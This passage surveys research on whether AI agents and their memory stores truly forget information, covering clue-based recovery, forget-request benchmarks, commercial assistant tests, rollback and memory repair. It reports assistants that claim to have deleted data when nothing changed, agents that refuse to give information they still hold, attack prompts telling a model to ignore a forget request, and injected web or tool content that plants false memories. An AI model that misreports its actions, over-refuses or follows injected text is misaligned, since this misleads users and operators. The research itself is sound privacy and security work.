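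Residual recovery assumes that someone has already picked out the relevant records, which makes an attacker's task easier. But an average conversation in the benchmark is about 116,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and many current models can process that much at once, so an attacker who had the store could give a model all of it and ask about the secret. The residual figures don't measure how often that would work.

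### Why similarity search misses the clues

The operator's search ranks messages by how closely their embeddings match the deletion request. This works well for copies, which tend to discuss the same thing as the request in similar words. It works less well for clues, which often share only a name with the request.

In one benchmark case, a user asks the agent to forget that the firm their company hired belongs to the wife of the company's chief financial officer (CFO). A contract names the firm, Arden Advisory. A filing lists Nina Shah as its owner. A message about a dinner mentions the CFO, Ravi Shah, and his wife Nina. In all, seven clues establish four links: the hiring, the ownership, the marriage and Ravi's job. Two clues support each link, so the operator has to delete both clues for at least one link.

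The clues rank between 3rd and 141st in the search. Messages about the Arden Hotel, an advisory budget and a different Nina resemble the request but are irrelevant. The first twenty results contain two clues from different links. The model deletes both, but each link still has its other message, so the secret can still be derived. With thirty results, the model could delete both messages for one link, but it keeps one that reads like a routine note about a hire. It breaks the chain only with fifty results, when it deletes both messages about the marriage.

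Chains of relationships like this one were the hardest secrets to remove. After guided deletion, residual recovery averaged 72% for these chains, compared with 24% for secrets that depend on combining several values, such as payments that add up to a debt. Both averages exclude the design that retrieves whole sessions. Yet relationship chains have the smallest minimal cuts, so the hard part is finding the right messages to delete.

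Considering more results before choosing which to delete helps more than deleting more of them. On a subset of 144 secrets, with the same store and model as in the table, residual recovery was 52.1% after deleting ten messages chosen from twenty. Deleting all twenty lowered it only to 50.7% and removed about ten more irrelevant messages per secret. Deleting ten chosen from sixty lowered it to 39.6% and removed slightly fewer irrelevant messages than choosing ten from twenty.

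Even with sixty search results to choose from, guided deletion left 31–40% of secrets recoverable in two of the memory designs. It broke 92–93% of a secret's sufficient sets on average, but one intact set is enough to recover the secret. The authors suggest tracing clues by the names they mention instead of their wording, since every clue in the CFO case mentions Ravi, Nina or Arden, but they haven't tested this as a way of deleting.

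### Clues that nobody planted

The benchmark includes a trail of clues for every secret, so its results can't show how often real memories contain one. Wang and Zhang (2026) come closer to ordinary data in *MemLeak*. They created profiles of fictional people, each with 20 facts about things like location, work and preferences, and deleted half the facts without building a trail of clues for each.

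Memory systems that actually deleted the text leaked under 1% of the facts in response to direct questions. But when the researchers gave a model the remaining facts about the same person, it inferred 55 of 300 deleted ones (18.3%). With no information about the person, it inferred none. These profiles are also synthetic, and 20 tidy facts are very different from a year of messages. A real store has many more records that could contain clues, so 18.3% may well be too low for long-term users, but nobody seems to have measured this.

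Images also revealed some deleted facts. One fictional user had stored a preference for diving in warm tropical waters. After the researchers deleted the fact and the images attached to it, pictures attached to other facts still showed a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline, and a model inferred the preference from them. The model recovered 12.0% of 300 deleted facts from such images, and almost half of those couldn't be recovered from the remaining text. Having a model find and delete related images reduced the figure to 2.0%, but it also removed 21% of the images the user had wanted to keep.

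*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) studies models trained to take facts from a database instead of storing them in their weights. Raeesi and Roed deleted each fact along with every alternative wording of it, then asked the model about it with the database switched on and off. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time, so hardly anything came from the weights. With the database on, the rate was 0.7% for the model developers' own database and 13.6% for databases to which Raeesi and Roed had added entries leading to the same answer by another route.

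The second rate is high relative to the model's accuracy before the deletion, when it answered only about a third of those questions correctly. Neighbouring entries were enough for it to still answer a good part of the questions it had got right.

### How much else has to go?

Database researchers have faced this problem for longer, in a simpler form. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who wants a company to delete their salary band. The company can hide the value from queries, then wipe its bytes from the disk. But if every other engineer at the same level is in band B4, anyone who can see the employee's level can still infer their band. To prevent this, the company would have to delete the level too, and perhaps the job title and the manager's name.

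An earlier paper, *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025), requires only that nobody can infer more about a value after its deletion than they could before it was entered. In its example, a company's database holds Alice's area code, 949, and her city, Irvine, which has two possible area codes. If the city was entered first, the company can delete the area code and keep the city, because the city had already narrowed the options to two. If the area code was entered first, the company has to delete the city as well.

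By this standard, many of the recoveries in *MemCut* might not count as failures, because most of the clues come before the message that states the secret. A reader could have worked out the secret from those clues even if the user had never stated it. The database standard requires undoing the effect of one disclosure, while the benchmark requires that nobody can derive the fact from the store. Someone who asks an agent to forget a door code probably wants the code to be impossible to recover, but the operator may have agreed only to undo the disclosure.

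The database standard also requires a list of rules, such as which area codes belong to which city. A company can write these down for its own tables. For free text, the operator would need something that recognises that a dinner invitation and a company filing are about the same marriage. The guided deletions above show how often a model misses such connections.

Deleting clues can also reveal something. In the salary example, suppose team and job title predict pay only in band B3 and above. If the company deletes those fields only when they would give the salary away, anyone who notices they are missing learns that the employee is probably in band B3 or above.

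## Does an agent forget when it is told to?

Alice doesn't run the memory store, so she is likely to type "please forget my door code" into the chat. Google tells users that they can ask Gemini to remember something during a conversation, so asking it to forget seems just as natural.

When a user runs a delete command, fixed code removes the record it names. If the user asks in conversation instead, the model has to recognise the request as one to delete something and identify which records it covers. For example, "forget my door code" might also cover last year's code or the locksmith's invoice. The memory system then has to remove those records, which requires a delete operation and something that calls it. The user may not notice if one of these steps fails, because the model can reply "Done, I've forgotten it" even if nothing in the store has changed.

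A request to forget something can create another copy of it, because many memory systems process the request like any other message. If Alice writes "forget that my door code is 74200", the system may save that sentence, including the code.

### Tests on ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

Olga Ohrimenko tried three commercial assistants in August 2026 for the paper *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. She told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, a personal fact and then asked it to forget it, but the fact came up again in the next interaction.

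She removed a sensitive fact from Microsoft 365 Copilot's saved memories and also asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, and the entry disappeared from the list. But Copilot still referred to the fact later, because the original conversation was in the chat history.

The Gemini test used delete commands instead of a request. The user told Gemini 3.6 Flash that they lived in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user then deleted the two exchanges that named Paris. The remaining chat still included a remark about swimming in the Seine and a list of museums that began with the Louvre. When the user asked for help with a job advertisement that included a question about their preferred city, Gemini answered Paris. The test took place outside France, and the user had told Gemini at the start to rely only on the chat, so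 the answer probably came from the remaining messages.

These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often a supposedly forgotten fact returns. But even one case shows that an assistant's claim to have deleted something isn't good evidence that it did.

Ohrimenko informed the companies, and they acknowledged her reports. At least in its documentation, OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed anything since. Its help page from late October still says that forgetting a saved memory leaves the original chat in place, in the same words as in June, before the tests. ChatGPT's behavior therefore looks more like the documented design than a bug awaiting a fix. The October page also warns that if users turn memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in their history.

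It is less clear whether Microsoft and Google have changed anything. In June, Microsoft likewise told users to delete the saved memory and the chat history separately. Microsoft (2025) promised refreshed controls for saved memories in a notice first published in September 2025, but the notice's latest update, on 1 September 2026, mentions only a new timeline.

### A benchmark with a control version

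In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically tested requests of this kind with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 long conversations between an assistant and a fictional user. The conversations average 738 turns, and the longest has 3,500. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, generated the data. The users make 135 forget requests of six types, covering 269 facts.

| What the user wants forgotten | Example from the benchmark | Requests |
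|---|---|---|
| One fact | A routine medical examination in December 2024 | 32 |
| Several facts together | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a favourite cycling trail | 23 |
| A whole category | All financial information | 26 |
| An inference | How long the user has lived in their current home | 13 |
| A period of time | Everything from around June 2024 | 20 |
| An old value, in favour of a new one | Earlier restaurant preferences, now that the user prefers Italian | 21 |

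Some of the requests are blunt orders, and others avoid words like "forget" and "delete", but all make clear that the assistant must not keep the information.

Each conversation also has a control version, which is identical except that small talk of about the same length replaces every forget request and the assistant's confirmation. Without the control version, an agent with a very poor memory would score very well. Suppose Alice mentions her door code, asks the agent to forget it, and later gets the answer "I don't know your door code". The agent may have deleted the code, or it may never have saved it. If the agent can give the code in the control version, the forget request must be the reason it didn't give the code to Alice. If it can't, its "I don't know" earns no credit.

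The 1,742 questions test five things:

- Retention (224 questions): can the agent recall the fact in the control version?
- Efficacy (224): after the request, does the agent report that the fact is unavailable, without revealing it? For a replacement, does it give the new value?
- Preservation (150): does the agent still know things that nobody asked it to forget?
- Relearning (114): can the agent take in a new fact of the same kind, such as a new address after the user had the old one removed?
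- Attack (1,030): does the fact stay hidden when someone asks for it in a less direct way?

The agent got each question in a new session that contained nothing else, so its answer had to come from memory. A DeepSeek model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human annotator's on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a full-context baseline, which gives the model the entire conversation. They ran these with up to three models, making 19 combinations. The best combination, LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, handled 2 of the 135 requests correctly from end to end (1.5%). Two others each handled one correctly, and the remaining 16 handled none correctly.

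This pass rate is a harsh measure because the agent must correctly answer every question about the request and all the preservation questions for that conversation, about 15 questions on average. An agent with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only about a fifth of the requests. But the scores on individual kinds of question are also low, so the measure's strictness isn't the main reason for the poor results.

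### Why most requests change nothing

Memory designers have focused mostly on saving and finding information. Ding and colleagues list forgetting among the least implemented stages of agent memory, with 66 works that address it. The table shows what each system in BEMULA can do with a forget request and how well it did. Each pair of scores lists GPT-5.6-Luna first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second.

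| System | What it can do with a request | Efficacy (%) | Preservation (%) | Attack robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Store it as another message | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 |
| LightMem | Store it, and merge entries later, offline | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 |
| SimpleMem | Include it in a new note, leaving old notes as they are | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 |
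| A-MEM | Rewrite related notes | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 |
| Mem0 | Delete a fact, if its update step chooses to | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 |
| LangMem | Delete notes that its search finds | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 |
| Full context | Leave it in the conversation for the model to follow | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 |

Naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) saves every message verbatim and searches the saved messages when a question comes in. It can't delete anything, so it stores a request to forget a fact alongside the fact itself. Its efficacy is still above zero, probably because the search sometimes returns both and the model then leaves the fact out of its answer.

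LightMem can merge and update its entries, but only in an offline stage that the request didn't reach during the test, so the results don't show whether a later merge would have removed the facts. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. If Alice gives her code on Monday and asks the agent to forget it on Friday, Monday's note stays unchanged.

Mem0 can delete memories, but it was the worst at forgetting with GPT-5.6-Luna. It compares each new message with similar memories, then chooses whether to add, update or delete a memory. With that model, it failed every request to forget a single fact, and its wrong answers usually gave, word for word, the value it had been told to forget. A-MEM can't delete anything but did better, because a forget request sometimes led it to overwrite the note that held the fact. With the same model, its efficacy was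 46.2% for single facts and 52.0% for several facts together.

Xie and colleagues turned on LangMem's deletion feature, which is off by default. LangMem can delete only the notes that its search retrieves while it processes the request, and the search can miss more of them in a longer conversation. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem's efficacy fell from 66.7% in the ten shortest conversations to 21.9% in the ten longest.

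An operator can still delete a fact from these stores. Xie and colleagues never called a delete command on the user's behalf, because they wanted to know whether the system would act on the request alone. A developer could also give the model a delete tool to call whenever it recognises a request to forget. Ohrimenko points out that an attacker's hidden instructions might then trigger deletions. She suggests that the assistant show the user everything it is about to remove and ask for confirmation, which would also help clarify what "my door code" covers.

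A stronger model would probably be better at recognising requests to forget and judging their scope, but it could not remove a record from a store with no delete operation.

### Forgetting too much

An agent could keep the door code secret by wiping its memory or refusing to answer anything about Alice. The preservation questions are meant to detect both.

LangMem with GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest efficacy of any memory system with that model, but its preservation was only 20.0%. For example, it deleted a user's street address that no request had mentioned. Over-deletion may not explain the whole loss, because LangMem with this model also recalled only 50.4% of the target facts in the control version, where nobody asked it to forget anything. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem recalled 92.0% of those facts and its preservation was 74.0%, so its behaviour depends heavily on the model it uses.

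The full-context baseline can't delete too much, because it deletes nothing. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it had the highest efficacy in the study, 53.6%, but it failed 81 of the 150 preservation questions. In 66 of those failures, the model gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information, although the information was in its context. It would be as if Alice asked the agent to forget her door code and it then wouldn't tell her when she starts work. An operator who tested only whether the agent still gave out the code would count this as a success.

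Broad requests were especially hard. To forget "all my financial information" or "everything around June 2024", the system has to find many entries and leave the rest alone. Only LangMem and the full-context baseline ever exceeded 30% efficacy on these two types of request. Relearning caused less trouble. Every relearning score was at least 71.1%, so the agents rarely treated "forget my address" as an instruction never to store an address again.

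The conversations are synthetic and all come from one generation process, and real users may phrase their requests less clearly. Fifty conversations are too few to rank the systems precisely. For example, LangMem's lead over the full-context baseline with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is within the margin of error. The low efficacy is more certain, since none of the 95% confidence intervals exceeds about 60%.

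### Old values under new ones

When users asked the agent to forget an old value and remember a new one, every system scored at least 61.9% on efficacy with the two stronger models. Replacement therefore looks like the exception, but the test covers only the current value. If Alice writes "forget 74218, my code is 74200 now", an agent that stores both codes and gives the newer one gets full marks.

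The attack questions show that the systems still retain the old value. They ask about the fact indirectly, ask the model to confirm a guess, claim authority, tell the model to ignore the earlier request, or lead up to the fact through related facts. No system scored above 30.5% for attack robustness on replaced values.

An attack counts as withstood in the robustness score only if it reveals the fact in the control version and fails after the request to forget. An attack that fails in both versions earns no credit, so a robustness of 30% can mean that fewer than 70% of attacks succeeded. Xie and colleagues write that LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leaked the fact in roughly two thirds of attacks, a figure that may be too high for this reason.

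The most effective attacks depended on the system's design. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the full-context baseline was weakest when the question included an instruction to ignore the request to forget, because that request was itself only an instruction. The systems that deleted little were usually weakest against plain indirect questions and yes-or-no guesses. These involve no trickery, so a user could bring back a "forgotten" fact by accident.

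An outdated restaurant preference does little harm, but a former name or address can do more, because the user may have wanted the agent to forget exactly that information.

Earlier benchmarks test whether agents replace old information and call this forgetting, which can give the impression that agents already forget well. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), for instance, defines selective forgetting as noticing when new information contradicts the old and overwriting it. An agent can do well on such a test by preferring the latest fact, even if the earlier one is still stored.

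### An instruction inside one conversation

When the whole history is in the context window, a forget request is just an instruction to ignore part of the text. Ohrimenko measured how well this works with two small OpenAI models that kept the conversation in memory. Their standing instructions told them to remove anything the user asked them to. In the first test, the user shared facts about themselves and then asked the model to remove one. Before the request, the models answered every question about these facts correctly. Afterwards, gpt-4.1-nano still answered 96% of the questions and gpt-5-nano 98.5%, compared with 2.5% for DeLLM, a system that actually deletes the messages.

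In the second test, which used 40 facts about fictional authors, gpt-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 75% to 70%, while gpt-5-nano's rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that accuracy may have risen because each request repeated the fact, which put a new copy closer to the question. The increase is only two or three answers, so it could also be due to chance.

*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same ability in more advanced models. Its benchmark, ICF-Bench, has about 2,000 dialogues in which the model should disregard some information and keep using the rest. The models did well when there was nothing to disregard but struggled significantly when there was. Models that were better at remembering were not correspondingly better at forgetting, so progress on ordinary memory tests can't be expected to solve this problem. The effect of longer contexts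 varied by scenario.

Training can make models comply more often, at least in older experiments. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) reports on Llama 2 models that learned to withhold specified knowledge when the prompt told them to. On material like that used in training, the 7-billion-parameter version withheld 85.0% of what it should have and still answered 80.0% of the other questions. On unfamiliar material, it withheld 92.3% but answered only 42.7% of the other questions, which is the blanket refusal problem again. The paper's subtitle describes this behavior as pretending to forget, which counts only as silence under the four standards of erasure.

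## Can an agent be rolled back to before it learned something, and at what cost?

Resetting a session can discard useful work along with the information a user wants the agent to forget. Suppose Alice's agent has spent the morning comparing insurance offers when a tool result brings her door code into the conversation. She wants to remove the code but keep the comparison, and a session reset would discard both. A rollback instead returns the agent to a point saved before the code appeared, so it can continue from there without the code.

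An operator might roll back the running session, the persistent memory store, or both. The session is simpler to roll back because the software can run it again.

### The twin session

Yao and colleagues treat a session as a series of steps. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a user's message, a tool result or a note loaded from memory. The observation and the agent's previous state together determine its new state:

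Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The state R is everything in the running agent that the software could rebuild, including the KV cache, the working notes, and any tool calls the agent has planned but not yet made. F is the model and the software around it.

The target is the information the agent should forget, which it first receives at step τ. A hypothetical copy of the agent receives the same observations, except that the one at step τ lacks the target. Forgetting is exact if the agent ends up in the same state as this copy.

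Suppose the session has T = 40 steps and the door code arrives at step τ = 31. The cost of exact forgetting then follows from three observations:

1. Steps 1 to 30 need no work. The agent and its twin start in the same state and receive the same 30 observations, so they are still in the same state after step 30. If the software saved that state, the operator already has it.
2. Steps 31 to 40 have to run again. From step 31 on, the model reads a state that contains the code, so every later reply, plan and cache entry may depend on it. Some probably don't, but the operator could prove this only by tracing which words influenced which, and the argument assumes that nobody can.
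3. Running them again takes 10 steps. The state after step 30 is the last one that the agent shares with its twin, and each use of F moves the agent forward by one step. In general, exact forgetting takes T − τ + 1 steps, which here is 40 − 31 + 1 = 10.

Rolling the agent back to before it learned the code means redoing 10 steps, a quarter of the 40 it would take to run the whole session again without the code. If the code had arrived at step 2, the operator would have to redo 39. The more the agent has done since it learned the code, the more the operator has to redo, so requesting a rollback early saves work.

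This is a worst-case bound for operators who can only read stored states and run the agent. It counts steps, which can differ a lot in computing time. A model processes existing text much faster than it writes new text, so redoing a step that only rereads a recorded document takes little time.

### How selective replay works

Yao and colleagues turn this argument into a procedure called selective replay:

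1. Find the source. The software looks up in a provenance graph which item brought in the target, and at which step.
2. Go back to a checkpoint from before that step. The checkpoint only has to record a position in the text and point to a saved copy of the tools' environment. The KV cache stores its entries in text order, so the software can cut it off at that position.
3. Remove the target from the observation and keep the rest. "The door code is 74200 and the cleaner comes on Friday" becomes "The cleaner comes on Friday".
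4. Run the later steps again. The model writes new replies, plans and summaries. Tools that only look things up can run again or return their recorded results. A tool with real consequences, such as one that sends email, runs only as a simulation, and the software checks the ID of each call so that the real action doesn't happen twice.

The checkpoints are small, at no more than 4.4 KB of data in the experiments. If the nearest one is much earlier than the target, the rollback takes longer but is just as exact.

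### Tests on live sessions

Yao and colleagues compared selective replay with nine alternatives in 280 sessions from three task suites. In LongMemEval, the target was a fact loaded from memory. In ToolSandbox and AgentDojo, the target came in a tool result, which the user might never have seen. Each session continued for twelve turns after the target arrived, and then the agent got a new task. This task usually required the target, such as booking an appointment near the user's home.

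The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent revealed the target, for LongMemEval, ToolSandbox and AgentDojo, in that order. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| What the operator does | Revealed in the new task | Revealed under any of six kinds of question | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86%, 100%, 97% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 36 |
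| Deletes the memory record | 86%, 100%, 97% | – | 36 |
| Tells the agent to forget | 38%, 72%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 55 |
| Removes the source but keeps summaries and plans | 84%, 94%, 39% | 80%, 97%, 73% | 200 |
| Removes the source and everything derived from it | 0%, 0%, 0% | – | 36 |
| Runs the whole session again without the target | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1,235 |
| The same, with ordinary caching | 0%, 0%, 0% | – | 202 |
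| Selective replay | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 133 |

Deleting the memory record made no difference because the session had already loaded the fact. The deletion might still have helped in the next session, which this experiment didn't cover.

Agents instructed to forget something still revealed it in 87–100% of sessions when asked "what were you told to forget?" The instruction appeared to work perfectly on AgentDojo only because the new task there never required that information.

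Removing the source and everything derived from it stopped the leaks with almost no overhead. But the agent then lacked summaries and plans that the twin would have had, so it made different tool calls. Selective replay left no such gaps. With matched random seeds, its output was identical to a full rerun's in all 450 comparisons.

### Acting on a forgotten preference

All these figures count sessions in which the target appeared as text, but an agent can also act on information without mentioning it. To test for this, Yao and colleagues gave the agent a preference that ruled out one of two nearly identical providers, then revoked the preference and asked it to choose between the two.

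An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the excluded provider 32% of the time. After the operator removed the source but kept the summaries, the agent avoided the provider in 80% of episodes. After a forget instruction or deletion of the memory record, it avoided the provider every time. With selective replay, the rate was 32%, the same as for the agent that had never seen the preference. None of the agents ever gave the revoked reason, so a text search for it would have found nothing.

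Blanking out a list of forbidden words throughout the transcript, including the summaries, also failed, with a rate of 100%. Adding the excluded brand's name to the list lowered the rate to 35%, close to the twin's. Blanking out words works only if the operator knows in advance which ones convey the preference, and the model may have paraphrased them.

The gap between 80% and 32% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 30 episodes, each run with the providers in both orders.

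### Where the savings come from

Ordinary prompt caching alone achieves most of selective replay's headline reduction in recomputed tokens. A full rerun recomputes 1,235 tokens without caching and 202 with it, while selective replay recomputes 133.

The remaining difference depends on how the researchers built the sessions. Half of the later turns were unrelated to the target. The software could identify those turns and reprocess their recorded text instead of having the model write it again. When every later turn depended on the target, selective replay saved nothing over a rerun with caching. An operator of a real agent would seldom know for certain which turns were independent.

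On LongMemEval, rollback took fewer tokens the later the target arrived, from 1,218 when it arrived in the first turn to 162 when it arrived in the last. A full rerun without caching always took 1,330.

These sessions are very short. A chat in Hermes Agent can run for weeks, and if the target arrived on the first day, the operator would have to replay nearly all of it. For a chat that long, it might well be better to start a new session and give the agent a summary, although someone would have to check that the summary was clean.

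### Deleted text in the KV cache

Cutting only the target's own entries out of the KV cache and keeping everything after them would take even less compute. When Yao and colleagues tried this, the agent still revealed the target in 63% of LongMemEval sessions, 93% of ToolSandbox sessions and 13% of AgentDojo sessions. Its tool calls also differed more from the twin's than if the operator had done nothing, because removing entries from the middle damages the state the model reads.

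The paper attributes the leakage to traces of the target in neighbouring entries, which the model computed while the target was still in its context. These models do work that way, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect, because the agent's later answers and summaries were still in the cache and often repeated the target in plain words. Leakage fell to zero once the researchers removed those as well.

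Lin and colleagues describe clearer evidence from R²ECAP, a study which found that a model could make different decisions depending on whether it reused a cached state or recomputed the state from the same visible text. The difference therefore came from the context in which the server had built the cache.

The usual prompt caches of commercial models avoid this problem because they reuse only exact matches. When the operator resends the conversation without the code, the server can reuse the part before the change but must recompute the rest.

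Other designs are riskier. Lin and colleagues also describe KVUse, a recommendation system that stores a user's profile as cached state and reuses that state with different opening texts. If such a system deleted a fact from the written profile but kept the old state, the model could keep using a fact that no longer appeared in its text.

### What a replay takes for granted

The proof depends on three assumptions. The first is that the model always gives the same output for the same input, or that the software records the random choices. Commercial models don't generally guarantee this. Without this assumption, a replay can match the twin only on average. Yao and colleagues found no detectable difference in that case, but they note that this doesn't prove the two equivalent.

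The second is that the later observations would have been the same without the target. This is reasonable for a weather report or a file, but much less so for a person. Suppose the agent repeats the code at step 32, and Alice replies at step 33, "No, that's the back door." The twin would not have repeated the code, so Alice would not have written that reply. The replay then contains her reply without the message it answers, and the agent could guess from it what is missing.

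The third assumption, that no action after step τ has taken effect outside the agent, matters most. If the agent emailed the code to the cleaner at step 34, the replay restores the agent, but the email stays in the cleaner's inbox.

Replay also requires the software to keep a record of every observation, and the code stays readable there unless the operator edits the record too.

Selective replay seems best suited to hostile content, which a detector often flags only after the agent has read it. When the only defense was to block the agent from passing flagged text to certain tools, the agent repeated the text elsewhere in 92–100% of sessions. Adding selective replay reduced this to zero.

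### Restoring a memory store from a snapshot

Replay repairs only one session. If the agent has written to persistent memory, later sessions will load what it wrote, so the operator has to roll back that memory as well.

The simplest way to roll an agent back is to keep snapshots, complete copies of the store at different times. Suppose the operator takes one every night. On day 10 the agent reads a malicious page and saves a false note, and on day 20 the operator notices. Restoring the snapshot from the night of day 9 removes the note and everything the agent derived from it in the store. The operator doesn't need a provenance graph or even a list of what went wrong.

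The restored store also lacks all the correct information the agent learned in those eleven days. If Alice changed her door code on day 15, the agent will go back to giving out the old one.

A rollback can also restore deleted information. Suppose the agent stored Alice's code on day 5 and the operator deleted it at her request on day 12. The snapshot from day 9 still contains it. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback as the old store with today's deletions and access rules applied. The operator needs a list of the deletions made since the snapshot, and the rollback must leave that list unchanged. Preferably, the list identifies the deleted records without repeating their contents.

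The false note can also return from places the snapshot doesn't cover. If a background process still has the transcript from day 10, it may write the same note again. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed on harmful goals through shared files after the researchers had disabled the memory feature. Restoring only the memory store would leave such files in place.

### Picking the right version

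With nightly snapshots, a rollback can erase up to a day of good memories from before the corruption, as well as everything stored since. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) avoids losing those earlier memories by saving a snapshot of the whole store every time the agent writes to it. After a rollback, the agent reads only from the restored version.

Users can choose a version by describing it, for example "go back to before I told you about the move". On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the software picked the right version for only 20.5% of such requests, and the right version was among its top five candidates for 38.9%. On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, it picked the right version for at least a third of requests.

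Restoring the wrong version either leaves some of the unwanted information in place or discards more than the user intended. The mistake may also be hard to correct, because ChronoMem deletes all versions later than the restored one. Ohrimenko suggests that the assistant ask the user to confirm before deleting, and this would help here too.

Restoring an earlier version works better than telling the model to ignore what came later. The researchers scored answers about the earlier period by how closely they matched the correct ones. With Llama 3.1 8B on LoCoMo, the score was 36.1% after a rollback and 2.3% when they only told the model to answer as if a rollback had happened. Searching the full memory without a rollback scored 28.9%. These scores measure answer quality, so they don't show how often an agent revealed something from after the restored version.

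Frequent snapshots also multiply the copies of a secret. If every write adds one record and triggers a snapshot, and Alice's code is in the tenth of 1,000 records, then 991 of the 1,000 snapshots contain it. Together, the snapshots hold about half a million copies of the store's 1,000 records. If an operator deletes the code from the current store but keeps the old snapshots, nearly all the copies of the code remain.

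### Version histories in commercial products

Some companies sell agent memory with a version history. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes one such service, Memory Bank, which saves a new revision whenever a memory changes. Operators can return a single memory to an earlier revision, so if a false note has affected five memories, they have to find all five and roll back each one. To make this easier, they can label revisions with their source and search by label.

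Google keeps revisions for 365 days by default. If someone deletes a memory, its revisions stay available for up to 48 hours, during which the operator can restore the memory. If Alice writes "forget 74218, my code is 74200 now" and the service treats this as an update, the old code can stay in the revision history for a year, whereas deletion would limit that to two days. Operators can shorten the retention period or turn revisions off, but then they lose the ability to roll back.

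Anthropic's service for running agents, Claude Managed Agents, starts each session with a fresh context and keeps long-term memory in separate stores. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory adds a version that later changes don't overwrite, and the versions an agent writes are linked to its session. An operator who discovers that a session went wrong can therefore look up what the agent wrote during it.

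Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says customers can roll back to an earlier version. There doesn't seem to be a command for this, since Anthropic's *Memory Versions* only includes operations for listing, retrieving and redacting versions. i-SCOOP's *claude managed agents memory* says the operator fetches the old text and writes it back as a new version. It also says versions are kept for 30 days, with recent ones kept longer.

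Deleting a memory doesn't delete its versions, according to Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*. To remove a door code from the history, the operator has to redact each version that contains it. Redaction erases the text but keeps the record of who changed what and when. According to i-SCOOP, the current version of a live memory can't be redacted, so the operator has to write a new version first.

Tools that rewind a conversation cover less than their names may suggest. Su and colleagues compare several of them:

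| Tool | What it takes back | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem | The whole memory store | Effects outside the store |
| Google Memory Bank | One memory at a time | Other memories derived from it |
| Session rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit | One session's state and files | Data shared across sessions, and outside systems |
| Session tools in OpenAI's Agents SDK | Recent items in a conversation | Long-term memory |

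An operator can also avoid some rollbacks by giving an agent read-only access to any memory store it doesn't need to change, as Anthropic recommends. Anthropic warns that agents can write to attached stores by default, so hostile text from a web page may end up in a store and look trustworthy to an agent in a later session.

### Repairing only what was affected

Selective repair is meant to keep the good memories that would be lost by restoring a snapshot. The software traces which memories the agent derived from a bad or deleted item, removes them, and rebuilds those it still can.

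Deleting only the original item is often not enough to undo what an agent has learned. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that turn past work into reusable skills and then learn new skills from the old ones. When some harmful skills lowered performance, deleting them recovered little of the loss. Also deleting the skills learned from them recovered more, but not all.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a repair method with four stages. Here is how it would work if the operator deleted Alice's message about her door code:

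1. Withdraw: the software takes the fact, the daily summary and the profile entry out of use, so the agent can't rely on them during the repair.
2. Rebuild: it writes a new summary from the day's other messages, then a new profile entry from the new summary. It can't rebuild the fact, which had no other source.
3. Validate: it tests the new versions.
4. Republish: it puts those that pass back into use, provided that everything they depend on has also passed.

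Rebuilding an item requires model calls, so the software chooses which items to rebuild. Each item i has a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ, and the software looks for the selection with the highest total of wᵢ − λcᵢ, where λ sets the weight given to cost. It can select an item only if it also selects the items on which that item depends.

Suppose λ is 0.3, the new summary has a value of 0.5 and a cost of 2, and the new profile entry has a value of 3 and a cost of 2. The summary alone scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it isn't worth rebuilding by itself. But the profile entry scores 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and depends on the summary, so the software rebuilds both, for a combined score of 2.3. A standard algorithm finds the exact best selection, even for large stores.

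Zhao and colleagues tested the method on ToolBench, a collection of tool-using tasks, and MemoryArena, which has long tasks spread over many sessions. They looked at deleting an item, correcting it, and moving to a new version of a tool. The percentages are shares of the affected memories, excluding those the software ruled out from the start as impossible to rebuild.

| Benchmark and event | Rebuilt by MemoRepair | Rebuilt by attempting every repair | MemoRepair's cost relative to attempting every repair |
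|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 61% |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 57% |
| ToolBench, new tool version | 36.5% | 38.7% | 66% |
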